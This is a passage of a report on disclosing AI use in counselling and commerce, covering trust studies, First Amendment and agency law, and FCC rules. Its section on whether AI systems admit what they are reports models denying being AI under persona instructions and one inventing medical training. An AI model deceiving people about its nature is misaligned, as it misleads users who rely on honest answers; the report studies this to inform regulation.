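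Comfort also loses some of its value when people think it came from a machine. Rubin and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 participants, which *Calibrating trust in generative artificial intelligence for clinical communication* summarises. People found identical AI-written replies more empathetic and supportive when the label credited a human. Hatch and colleagues saw something similar in their couple-therapy test, where readers scored replies out of 35:

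| Who readers thought had written the reply | Therapist's replies | ChatGPT's replies |
|---|---|---|
| A therapist | 28.8 | 30.0 |
| ChatGPT | 22.7 | 25.5 |

In both rows, readers preferred ChatGPT's writing but gave higher scores to replies they believed a therapist had written. The readers guessed who wrote each reply, and someone who disliked a reply may have guessed ChatGPT for that reason. The table is therefore weaker evidence than an experiment that assigns the labels at random.

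One such experiment measured whether people felt heard, which matters on a counselling line. Participants described a difficult situation of their own and got a reply from a human or an AI, with a label that was sometimes false. People felt more heard by the AI's replies, but less heard when a reply was labelled as AI. According to *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, the two effects roughly cancelled out, so people felt equally heard by a human and an AI when both labels were true.

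Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, asked 152 participants to imagine misfortunes, such as arriving to visit a father who had died in his sleep. Each time, the participant picked a reply from one of two decks, truthfully labelled "HUMAN" and "AI". Over four studies, people picked the human deck more often, but rated the AI's replies higher when they picked them. Undergraduate research assistants wrote the human replies in the first study, which may seem a weak comparison, but a later study used better replies, some from trained crisis responders. A more serious weakness is that participants decided when to see an AI reply, so people who like AI probably supplied more of its ratings.

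Experiments that label a stranger's message are also a poor model of an established relationship. *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* reports that patients in focus groups generally said their opinion of their own doctor would not change if the doctor used AI. Those who had known a doctor for years relied on that history. However, they were discussing doctors who use AI as an aid, and people may be more forgiving in a discussion than when they actually find out. For someone who has confided in Anna for a year, the relationship might make the news worse, because they trusted a person who did not exist. Testing this properly would mean deceiving real therapy clients and then telling them, which ethics boards are unlikely to approve.

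### Two ways to read a fall in trust

The broadest evidence that disclosing AI use reduces trust comes from 13 experiments by two business professors, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann. According to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, the experiments had more than 5,000 participants, who consistently trusted people less after those people admitted to using AI. Trust fell less among participants who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it still fell. It made no difference whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when people disclosed it themselves.

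Hiding the use of AI is therefore a gamble. Suppose, for illustration, that a clinic loses 10 units of trust if it discloses its use of AI and 15 if it hides it and is exposed. Hiding it then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure is below two in three (10 divided by 15). The chance may be well below that if readers can barely tell ChatGPT's replies from a therapist's. Clinics would then have a selfish reason to keep quiet, and an honest clinic would lose clients to those that did. That is a good argument for compulsory disclosure. A mandate would not remove the loss of trust, but all competitors would have to bear it.

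The same fall in trust can support opposite conclusions about disclosure. It may show that the use of AI is material. If patients are less willing to book a doctor who uses AI, a doctor who hides it gets some bookings that patients would not otherwise have made. Or it may show that disclosure makes people reject good help. A client who felt well understood may leave because of a one-sentence disclosure and then have nobody to write to at night.

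The argument that AI gives good help is no defence to a deception claim, because the FTC takes clients' preferences as given. It is better suited to a legislature deciding whether to require notices at all. Its supporters would then need evidence that clients recover as well with AI as with a human professional, but these experiments measured ratings, usually of single replies. They would also have to explain why a clinic with excellent AI should conceal it rather than tell clients how well it works.

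A drop of a quarter of a standard deviation in ratings does not show that anyone would leave. Willingness to book is closer to the choices that consumer law protects. Honest labelling would also benefit human professionals. In the couple-therapy test, readers gave the lowest scores to therapists they mistook for ChatGPT. If clients could count on a notice whenever a machine was writing, they would be less suspicious of a therapist's own words.

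Any of these findings could become outdated. Schilke and Reimann, writing for the University of Arizona, say it is unclear whether the penalty will persist as AI becomes more common and perhaps more reliable.

### What disclosure costs a seller

Purchases are better evidence of disclosure's effects than ratings are. A 2019 field experiment by Luo and colleagues randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to receive sales calls from a chatbot or a human. The chatbot sold as well as proficient salespeople when it did not identify itself. When it said at the start that it was a chatbot, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who were told were curt and thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less caring.

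*Selling in the Wild* (2026), a randomised field study of an AI sales agent on company websites, treats it as known that early disclosure reduces purchases. The study can't measure the effect of disclosure itself, because its agents always identified themselves as AI in the greeting and whenever a visitor asked.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment suggests that disclosure can have almost no effect on how persuasive a chatbot is. Their chatbot, which ran on a GPT-5.6 model, argued for one of 60 policies, and participants rated their support on a 100-point scale before and after the chat. Support rose by 12.6 points among people who saw no label and by 13.1 points among people who saw a prominent AI label before the chat and a banner throughout it. The results rule out a labeling effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction.

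The two experiments differ in nearly everything, including the year, the channel and the bot's purpose, but one difference probably explains much of the gap. Customers who answered the phone in 2019 had every reason to expect a person, so the disclosure was news to them, while the UK participants already knew they were dealing with a bot. The 2019 figure is therefore a poor guide to what a notice would cost a shop whose website chatbot nobody mistakes for a clerk. It is more relevant to a clinic whose clients believe Anna is a person, because disclosure costs a business most when its customers were most mistaken.

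### What makes a notice work

People can remember a notice without using it. Of the participants who saw the AI label, 97.8% recalled it correctly, though it had not changed how much the chatbot influenced them. Of those who saw no label, 29.5% mistakenly recalled one. A business that surveys its customers to prove they saw its notice should expect some of them to be wrong.

A more detailed notice did reduce the chatbot's influence. A third group saw the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much as in the other groups. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but they were not noticeably angrier. Since the notice quoted an order to hide something, a milder statement of purpose might have had less effect.

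A notice seems to change people's behaviour when it contains something they did not know and would want to guard against. "This is an AI" is such a notice on a message line where clients expect a therapist. Where clients already know the chatbot is software, they would learn more from being told that the clinic has instructed it to recommend extra paid sessions. The bot disclosure laws require only the statement about AI. The FTC's 2026 proposal on hidden aims comes closer to covering instructions like the clinic's.

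Ordinary shop labels may be too weak to inform customers. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping experiment in which some participants saw explicit labels disclosing that the chatbot was promoting products. After the researchers explained the manipulation to everyone, the sales rate in the labelled group fell by 5.0 percentage points, practically the same drop as in groups that had seen no disclosure. The labels had evidently told people very little.

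There is less evidence on timing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that warns users about manipulative chatbot messages, and reports that people in a pilot paid less attention when a warning took effort to open. The resulting design shows one compulsory warning after the user has had time to read the message that triggered it, with further detail on request. That delay makes sense for a warning about a particular message, but a notice that the other party is an AI has to come first, because a client may confide something in the first line. Luo and colleagues found that late disclosure reduced sales less than early disclosure did, presumably because the bot had already made its pitch. This gives sellers an incentive to disclose late, which is a good reason for rules such as New Jersey's that require the notice at the outset.

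Repeating the notice may do harm. In an opinion paper of February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo criticise laws that make chatbots regularly remind users that they are not human. University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* sets out their reasoning. Users of companion chatbots become attached even though they know they are talking to software, contrary to the assumption behind the laws. Many confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip. An isolated person may then be reminded that their only source of support isn't real. The researchers fear that in extreme cases this could encourage suicide, and point to a young person whose final message expressed a wish to join the chatbot.

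Their argument relies on other people's studies, not on a trial in which some users got reminders and others didn't. One message cannot show what caused a death, and evidence that people become attached despite knowing that they are talking to a chatbot doesn't show that reminders strengthen the attachment. Users who know also react differently. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, a study of a chatbot for stress, one participant said that "the fact that it was a chatbot made it annoying", while another found a message "kind" despite knowing that it was automated.

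Still, the argument conflicts with the European Commission's expectation of periodic reminders where users may be in distress, because the two researchers think reminders are most likely to hurt in those conversations. Their objection hardly applies to a client who thinks Anna is a person, because that client has not yet learned the truth. A clinic could meet both concerns by telling clients clearly at the start that they are talking to an AI, keeping an unobtrusive label on screen, and bringing in a human instead of showing another banner when a client sounds desperate.

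### Do AI systems admit what they are?

Some disclosure rules, such as Utah's general one, protect only customers who ask, so the protection is only as good as the answer.

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, tested six models in text. The researchers asked 20 versions of questions such as "Are you a human?" under 35 sets of instructions, ten times each, and counted evasive replies as failures. As plain helpful assistants, most of the models nearly always said that they were AI. For most of them, an instruction to be a 20-year-old woman called Jane could cut the rate to under 50%, although it didn't ask the model to lie. When the instructions forbade the model to say that it was AI, every model admitted it less than 1.5% of the time. Adding an instruction to disclose when asked raised the rate, but it stayed below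 25%.

Two of the models could also speak, and they answered differently by voice than in text. GPT-4o was more honest by voice. Testing a clinic's chat assistant therefore doesn't show how its phone assistant will answer. The study covered single questions in English and several models that developers have since replaced, so the exact rates matter less than how easily a name and an age changed them.

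AI models are less likely to disclose that they are AI when they are given a professional role. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (Diep, 2025) tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with indirect questions such as how they had acquired their knowledge. The models mentioned being AI in at least 99.8% of responses without a professional role, but in 36.2% with one. The rate was 60.1% for a financial adviser and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon, and only 3.8% of first answers in the neurosurgeon role mentioned AI. One model described having gone through medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations. Larger models did not reliably disclose more often.

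The models were partly following Diep's instructions, which gave the neurosurgeon 25 years of experience, and nobody had asked them directly whether they were AI. But a client is more likely to ask Anna where she trained than whether she is a language model, and a made-up residency misleads the client just as much.

When Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the instructions for the neurosurgeon role, disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%, and telling the model that it was "roleplaying" lowered it to 12.4%. With the first instruction, one model's disclosure rate rose by 89.5 percentage points and another's fell by 8, so a clinic can't assume that the instruction works on the system it has bought.

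Systems that aren't playing a role also disclose little about their limits. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), 41 models answered mental health questions, and only 11% of the 35,055 answers stated that the model was not qualified to give medical recommendations. For 21 of the models, the figure was below 2%. By contrast, 85% of answers suggested seeing a professional. This suggestion appeared in 95% of answers to patients and caregivers, but in 66% of answers to users who presented themselves as clinicians.

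Developers can evidently do better than the worst of these figures, as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did in Spotlight PA's test.

Even a truthful system informs only the people who ask. In Jones and Bergen's game, interrogators knew that one of the two parties was a machine, yet they asked outright whether a party was human in only 19% of games. If 19 of every 100 clients asked Anna and got a truthful answer half the time, nine or ten would find out and as many would hear a lie. Under Utah's rule, each lie would be a breach by the clinic. A clinic that gives its system a name should therefore ask it whether it is human under the exact instructions it will use with clients, in several phrasings and on every channel, and repeat the test whenever the model or the instructions change.

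## Free speech and federal limits on disclosure laws

A business that loses customers when it discloses its use of AI has a reason to challenge the law requiring disclosure. In the United States, it has two main arguments. One is that the notice is compelled speech (speech required by the government), which the First Amendment restricts. The other is preemption, meaning that federal law overrides the state law. Few courts have applied either argument to a simple notice that a machine is answering, so lawyers have to reason from older cases and from lawsuits over other AI laws.

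### When the government may dictate a notice

Laws that regulate the content of speech usually face strict scrutiny. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than that interest requires, and few laws pass. A compulsory notice regulates content because the state decides what the business must say. A disclosure law is therefore much more likely to survive a challenge if a less demanding test applies.

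The easiest test for a disclosure law to pass comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require him to say so because a seller has little constitutional interest in keeping plain facts from customers. A state may require sellers to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

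California failed that test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). The state required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to tell clients that it offered free or cheap services, including abortions. The Court held that this notice was controversial and did not concern the clinics' own services. California also required unlicensed centres to state that they were not licensed medical facilities. Although this was a simple fact about the centres, the state lost on that notice too, because it had not shown that visitors were mistaken and the notice had to appear in advertisements in as many as thirteen languages. A billboard reading "Choose Life" would have needed 29 extra words in each language.

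When a state restricts what a business may say, courts usually apply the test from *Central Hudson* (1980). Commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something illegal gets no protection. Otherwise the state needs a substantial interest, and the restriction must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.

### "You are talking to an AI"

A notice that a machine is answering is short, true and about the service itself, so *Zauderer* easily covers it when the bot is selling shoes. States also have better evidence for requiring the notice than California had in *NIFLA*. Experiments have found that people often mistake chatbots for humans and that customers buy far less from a phone bot when it identifies itself.

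A counselling line is a harder case, because a message consoling a client isn't an advertisement. Elon Musk's xAI is making a similar argument against California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of their AI training data. According to the Institute for Law & AI, xAI wants courts to limit *Zauderer* to notices that prevent deception in advertising, or to speech that "proposes a commercial transaction". In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, but cautioned that xAI might have "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". The company has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta*.

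Not every court accepts this narrow reading. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit upheld a rule requiring meat labels to give the country of origin, although the rule's purpose was not to correct a deception. A win for xAI would also do more damage to AB 2013 than to a bot disclosure law, because a bot notice is meant to prevent deception. The clinic charges for its message line, so a state could argue that the notice describes what the client is buying.

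The state might win even if a court treated the whole conversation as fully protected speech. In *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a North Carolina law that made professional fundraisers tell potential donors what share of past gifts had reached the charities. But it added that a state could require fundraisers to disclose their professional status. That disclosure would tell donors who was speaking and still let the fundraiser choose what to say about the money, and a bot notice works in the same way.

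More elaborate notices are at greater legal risk. "This program cannot care about you" takes a side in an ongoing dispute about AI minds, so it is controversial. Texas's health care notice may not count as purely factual, since it can be inaccurate when a doctor uses AI only for drafting. Repeated reminders also take up more of the conversation, and some researchers suspect that they harm isolated users. FIRE, a free-speech group, objects to New York's requirement that companion chatbots keep reminding users that they are not human.

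### Lamo and Calo's case against bot disclosure

Lamo and Calo (2019), in *Regulating Bot Speech*, argue that enforcing a duty to disclose could expose anonymous speakers, even though the duty looks harmless at first because it doesn't censor anything. If a state accuses an anonymous political account of being an undisclosed bot, the easiest way for its owner to prove otherwise is to come forward, giving up the anonymity that the First Amendment protects. They also argue that disclosure laws fit poorly with states' goals and create "a scaffolding for censorship" that private companies and other governments could use. They value bots as a new medium that can inform, entertain and criticise.

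The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Cavalier Bot Regulation and the First Amendment's Threat Model* argues that imprecise labelling laws may silence the people they are meant to protect. Some proposals would have required platforms to label or remove suspected bots quickly, and platforms rushing to comply will sometimes remove human users by mistake.

Defenders of bot laws mostly respond to free speech objections by proposing narrower versions. In *Everything Is Not Terminator*, Weaver (2018) answered objections from the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He took a literal view of the First Amendment's protection for AI speech but still wanted California to pass an improved version of its bot bill. *I Smell a Bot*, a comment in the Houston Law Review, recommends widening the commercial part of California's law so that it no longer appears to single out political content.

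The anonymity objection is persuasive for a satirical social media account but has almost no force against a clinic, because clients know which clinic they are writing to and a regulator can ask for its logs without unmasking anyone. The poor-fit objection also depends on the law's goal. A label may not make voters more sceptical of propaganda, but it does tell a client that the therapist isn't the one replying.

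### Professional titles

A state has a stronger legal case when it punishes a false claim to a licence. Fraud is one of the few kinds of speech traditionally outside the First Amendment's usual protection, and misleading commercial claims fail the first step of the *Central Hudson* test. But a state can't punish every lie. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, though the main opinion distinguished lies told to obtain money or something else of value. Anna's false claim to a licence in version D of the clinic helps to sell counselling, so it is unprotected. When a user tells a chatbot to play a doctor, its claim to be one is closer to fiction.

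In *Friedman v. Rogers* (1979), the Court upheld a Texas ban on optometrists practising under trade names, partly because a name could stay the same while the optometrists using it changed. "Anna" raises the same worry, since a client may have come to trust the name when a person was using it.

A state would have more trouble restricting an accurate title. Delaware's ban on AI using nursing titles could apply even to a hospital that tells patients its "AI nurse" is software. The hospital could cite *Ibanez v. Florida* (1994), in which the Court protected a lawyer who truthfully advertised her accounting and financial planning credentials, because the state had no evidence that they misled anyone. Delaware could answer that Ibanez held those credentials, while no software holds a nursing licence. It would still have to explain why clearly labelling the software as AI wouldn't be enough.

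### *Chiles v. Salazar* and bans on AI therapy

In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court considered a 2019 Colorado law that forbade licensed counsellors to try to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's exploration of identity or transition. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor in Colorado, wanted to help minors who sought such changes, only by talking with them. Eight of the nine justices held that the law, as applied to Chiles, regulated speech by viewpoint, and they sent the case back for the lower courts to apply stricter review.

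Colorado had argued that it was regulating treatment, but the Court answered that Chiles's speech "does not become conduct just because the State may call it that." The ruling will make it harder for states to defend bans on AI therapy by calling a chatbot's words a medical service. In *SCOTUS to Colorado*, the technology industry group NetChoice interprets the ruling as reaching far beyond counselling.

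The Court also considered the older rules that Colorado compared to its law. It said informed-consent laws usually avoid strict scrutiny because they accompany a separate physical act that would be an assault without the patient's consent. Talk therapy involves no such act. A state that requires therapists to tell clients about AI should therefore defend the rule as a factual disclosure about a paid service rather than as informed consent. Malpractice suits leave room for protected speech because the patient must prove an injury. A licensing board that fines a clinic without proof of injury can't use that defence.

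Unlike Colorado's law, the bans are neutral between viewpoints. Illinois forbids AI to conduct therapeutic communication whatever view it expresses. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, summed up the message as "humans only need apply for therapy jobs". Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately that a law based on content but neutral between viewpoints would raise "a different and more difficult question", and that courts might review it less strictly. Justice Jackson dissented and would have deferred to the state, so three justices seem open to lighter review, two short of a majority.

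Illinois could also argue that its act is a licensing rule. The Court said that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a practitioner's qualifications, and a ban on unlicensed software fits that description better than a ban on one kind of advice. But the Court also noted that the first state bill to license counsellors dated from 1976, which it considered too recent to show a historical tradition.

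Lawyers disagree about how far *Chiles* goes. A critic writing for SCOTUSblog asks whether states can still regulate professional speech effectively. The majority called its ruling narrow, but *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope* (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026) reported in July that litigants were already citing it in other cases.

### Whose speech is a chatbot's answer?

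Software has no free-speech rights, so a company challenging a therapy ban must show that the ban restricts somebody's speech. A federal judge in Florida considered this question in May 2025 in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by a mother who alleges that a chatbot caused her 14-year-old son to kill himself. According to Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot*, the company compared its characters to those in video games, and the First Amendment protects video game makers. The judge let the company assert its users' right to receive speech but declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

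AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises the ruling. Bartholdi's *AI + 1A* (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects AI output because Americans have a right to receive ideas whatever their source, and because AI companies exercise editorial control when they choose training data and set their systems' aims. But in August 2026 a judge who refused to block California's limits on personalised feeds for minors treated such feeds as a "mirror" of users' interests, not as speech (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). A chatbot that follows a clinic's detailed instructions reflects more of its operator's choices than a feed based only on a teenager's clicks.

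The argument about editorial control has a drawback for companies. Character Technologies says that users create its characters, which helps it disown Emilie's false medical licence. If it also claimed Emilie's words as its own protected expression, Pennsylvania could use that claim to argue that the company held itself out as a doctor.

A therapist may therefore have the best chance of challenging Illinois's act. In version A of the clinic, a licensed therapist reads an AI draft, agrees with it and sends it to a client who has consented. The words are then the therapist's own, and a state that punishes the therapist for sending them comes close to what Colorado did to Chiles. Illinois could reply that the therapist is still free to write the same message without AI. The clinic's case is much weaker in version C, where no person chooses what Anna writes.

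### What the executive order can and cannot do

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025 with the aim of replacing state AI laws with a light national standard. The order itself displaces no state law. Only Congress, or an agency using power that Congress has given it, can do that. Under the text in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), federal officials had to use other means:

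- The attorney general had to create a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws.
- The commerce secretary had to list burdensome state laws, including any that compel developers or deployers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.
- States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national "reporting and disclosure standard for AI models" that would override conflicting state laws.
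- The FTC had to explain when the FTC Act displaces state laws that make AI models alter truthful output.

The part about compelled disclosure covers only disclosures that the Constitution already forbids, so it doesn't weaken valid notice requirements in bot laws. The risk from the communications standard is less clear. Its wording seems to be about developers' reports on their models rather than notices at the top of a chat, and the agency would have to show that Congress gave it power over AI models.

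The task force can also argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, but that argument is weak against a law requiring notice to clients inside the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected such a challenge to California's rules on pork, although nearly all the pork sold there came from other states.

The argument for a conflict with the FTC Act is even weaker when a law only requires businesses to tell customers they are dealing with an AI. Doing so breaks no federal rule against deception and may well keep a business from breaking one. The FTC's July 2026 proposal concerns laws that might lead developers to distort answers, and critics such as Bilal Sayyed deny that even those laws conflict with the Act. Courts have also rejected agencies' views on such conflicts. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court let a patient sue over an inadequate drug warning although the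 federal drug regulator had asserted that its labelling rules displaced such claims.

### The Colorado suit and the bills in Congress

In April 2026 xAI sued to block Colorado's 2024 AI act, and on April 24 the Justice Department moved to join the suit. It was the first time the department had intervened in a challenge to a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department based its argument on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, not on preemption (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, 2026). It alleged that the act forced developers to discriminate by protected characteristics such as race and sex, and allowed them to discriminate to promote diversity.

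Colorado replaced the act within weeks, so the department would have to make its argument against a different statute. The argument would not apply to a bot notice, because everyone who writes to the bot gets the same notice.

Congress, unlike the executive branch, could override state disclosure laws. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI systems, which could have covered bot disclosure laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill. A bipartisan draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan in June 2026 was much narrower. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

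The word "development" in the draft matters a lot to clinics. Maine's chatbot act applies to anyone who uses a bot in trade and sets no rules for building models, so the draft probably would not block it. The same is probably true of Illinois's therapy ban. The draft would be more likely to block a state rule that made developers build a notice into their systems, as the EU does. It is therefore safest for states to place the duty on the deployer.

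The draft could change, and it competes with other bills. Bullis (2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*) counted dozens of AI bills in both chambers. St. George (2026, *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs*) reported in mid-September that no vote on AI regulation was in sight.

### The safest rules

A ban on falsely claiming a licence to win clients is the rule most likely to survive a constitutional challenge, because the First Amendment doesn't protect that kind of lie. Utah's rule that a business must answer truthfully when a customer clearly asks about AI is almost as likely to survive. Neither rule helps a client who never asks and whose bot never mentions a licence.

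A law requiring a one-line notice that the client is dealing with an AI should survive a First Amendment challenge, especially if it applies only where a reasonable person could mistake the bot for a human, as Maine's act does. The state could then point to consumers who are mistaken, which California could not do in *NIFLA*. A duty to label every bot, including those that fool nobody, would need a stronger justification. Bans on AI therapy are the most vulnerable to challenge, because they stop a conversation that an informed client may want.

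A court could still strike down the notice. It could hold that *Zauderer* covers only advertising and that a counselling conversation is fully protected speech. It could also reason that the state is making speakers open with a statement that drives listeners away even when the help is good, as the steep fall in the phone bot's sales shows. Punishing only the businesses that actually deceive people would restrict less speech. After *NIFLA* and *Chiles*, several justices might find this argument attractive.

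The weakness in that argument is that the sales fell because customers learned a fact they cared about. Customers who are told the fact are still free to stay, and the Court's remark about fundraisers in *Riley* suggests that a state may require speakers to identify themselves. Punishing deception afterwards also works badly when clients never discover it. A cautious legislature can limit the duty to paid services, require a single clear notice and let each business choose its wording.

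## Whether the duty should extend to AI agents

Most disclosure duties protect the person who pays for or receives a service. AI agents often deal with other people on their principal's behalf, such as an insurer that must approve a treatment, a landlord, or the lawyer on the other side of a dispute. These people may also think they are talking to a human. The law protects them mainly by holding the principal responsible for what its AI agent tells them and agrees to.

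### Who is bound when software makes the deal

Open Casebook's *Agency Law* defines agency as a relationship between two persons who agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Software isn't a person and can't agree to anything, so an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. American courts often follow the Restatement of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law. One of its comments treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, even if it malfunctions in a way the user didn't expect. Under a federal statute, a contract isn't invalid merely because an "electronic agent" made it, as long as the law attributes the program's actions to the party bound by the contract. A business therefore usually can't escape a deal just because software made it.

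The rules on human agents still matter because they show how much concealment the law tolerates. Suppose Marta buys a delivery van for a bakery. If she names the bakery, the contract binds the bakery and normally not her. If she says only that she is buying for a client, the contract usually binds her too. If she doesn't mention that she is buying for anyone, the bakery is an "undisclosed principal", and Marta is liable as if she had bought the van for herself. Open Casebook's *Undisclosed Principal* (2025) explains that Marta is liable because the seller thought the deal was with her.

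The contract binds the bakery even though the seller had never heard of it. The economist Rasmusen (2004) explains this rule on efficiency grounds, arguing that disputes over agents' contracts involve trade-offs like those in accident law, where it often makes sense to put a loss on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply.

Hiding a principal can be profitable. In the 1960s Walt Disney's company bought thousands of acres in Florida through companies with unfamiliar names, so that landowners would not raise their prices. The law generally allows this. The Restatement lets the seller cancel only in narrow circumstances, such as when the agent falsely denied acting for anyone and knew that the seller would have refused to deal with the real buyer.

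A seller loses one protection when the buyer's agent is software. When a human agent hides the principal, the seller can at least sue the agent. Suppose a workshop accepts an emailed order from "Anna Reed", an AI agent for a company the workshop has never heard of, and nobody pays. The workshop cannot sue the AI agent, so it must find out which company used it before it can claim anything.

An AI agent may also do more than its principal wanted. Under a rule reproduced in Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, a person who carelessly lets others believe that a deal is being made on their behalf can be liable to someone who justifiably relies on that belief and suffers a loss as a result. Suppose a clinic sets up an AI agent only to collect information from insurers, and the agent accepts ten therapy sessions when the therapist had asked for twenty. The clinic may find it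 hard to withdraw that acceptance once the insurer has acted on it. The patient, who never agreed to the reduction, might have to appeal to get the other ten sessions.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known decision on whether a business is responsible for its chatbot comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website. The chatbot gave the impression that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it also linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid 1,630.36 Canadian dollars for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within a week. Air Canada refused, though a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

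In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so Air Canada was responsible for the information it gave, as it was for the information on any static page. Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care and ordered it to pay 812.02 dollars, including 650.88 in damages.

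The legal scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, cautioned that the ruling was a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. The lawyer Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, saw it as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Tribunal member Rivers did not discuss whether a system that generates its own sentences should be treated differently from one that repeats a script. It probably shouldn't, at least when a customer sues the business, because the customer can't tell which kind of system made the mistake.

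The case was about responsibility rather than disclosure. Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee, and nobody complained of being misled about that. Rivers also based the airline's duty of care on its relationship with a consumer. An insurer that relied on a false statement by a clinic's AI agent would need another basis for a claim, such as a contract with the clinic.

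### Calls with an AI voice

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA) restricts calls that use an artificial or prerecorded voice. With some exceptions, callers need prior consent to call a home line this way, according to the FCC (2024), the federal agency that regulates telephone networks. Most such calls to mobile phones also require consent. In February 2024 the FCC ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. Its rules also require the caller to identify the responsible person or business at the start, but not to mention the technology. If a clinic's AI agent phones a patient and opens with "This is Anna from the counselling clinic", it has identified the business responsible for the call but hasn't disclosed that Anna is software.

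The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers From Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) proposed that callers using an AI-generated voice disclose this at the beginning of each call. A business asking people to consent to artificial-voice calls would also have to tell them that these might include AI calls. The proposal covered only calls that a business makes, because the TCPA does not regulate how a business answers its phone. It would not require Anna to disclose anything when answering the clinic's own line.

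The National Consumer Law Center and three other groups supported a narrower rule in *Reply Comments in Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Saunders and Carter, 2024). They saw no need for a notice when a synthetic voice reads out an appointment time or a login code, because a human has decided the words and the listener has no reason to care how the sound was made. They wanted a notice when AI asks and answers questions, clones a particular person's voice, or falsely claims to represent a business or government agency. This distinction is sensible and would also work for AI agents that write, since someone who gets an automated reminder by email isn't confiding in it or bargaining with it.

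The proposal appears to have stalled. *FCC Robocall and AI-Call Disclosure Rules* (2026), a page by the AI voice company CallSphere, calls the rule unsettled and advises callers to disclose anyway. In October 2026 the FCC issued an order on how people opt out of informational calls and on banks' fraud alerts. The law firm Wiley's summary of the order, *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes* (2026), mentions no duty to disclose AI. According to Swenson's *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* (2026), the agency was also considering a request from the Club for Growth, a conservative group, to loosen the existing rules so that political groups could use artificial voices in unsolicited calls to mobile phones before the midterm elections.

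Even if the FCC adopted the proposal, courts might not follow it, because they are no longer bound by the agency's interpretations of the TCPA (JD Supra). In February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected an FCC rule that required written consent for automated telemarketing calls to mobile phones. The court reasoned that the statute requires "express consent" and does not distinguish between written and spoken consent (Holland & Knight, 2026). A business could make the same objection to a rule that consent must mention AI. The notice at the start of the call may have a firmer legal basis, because the statute requires the FCC to make callers who use artificial voices identify themselves.

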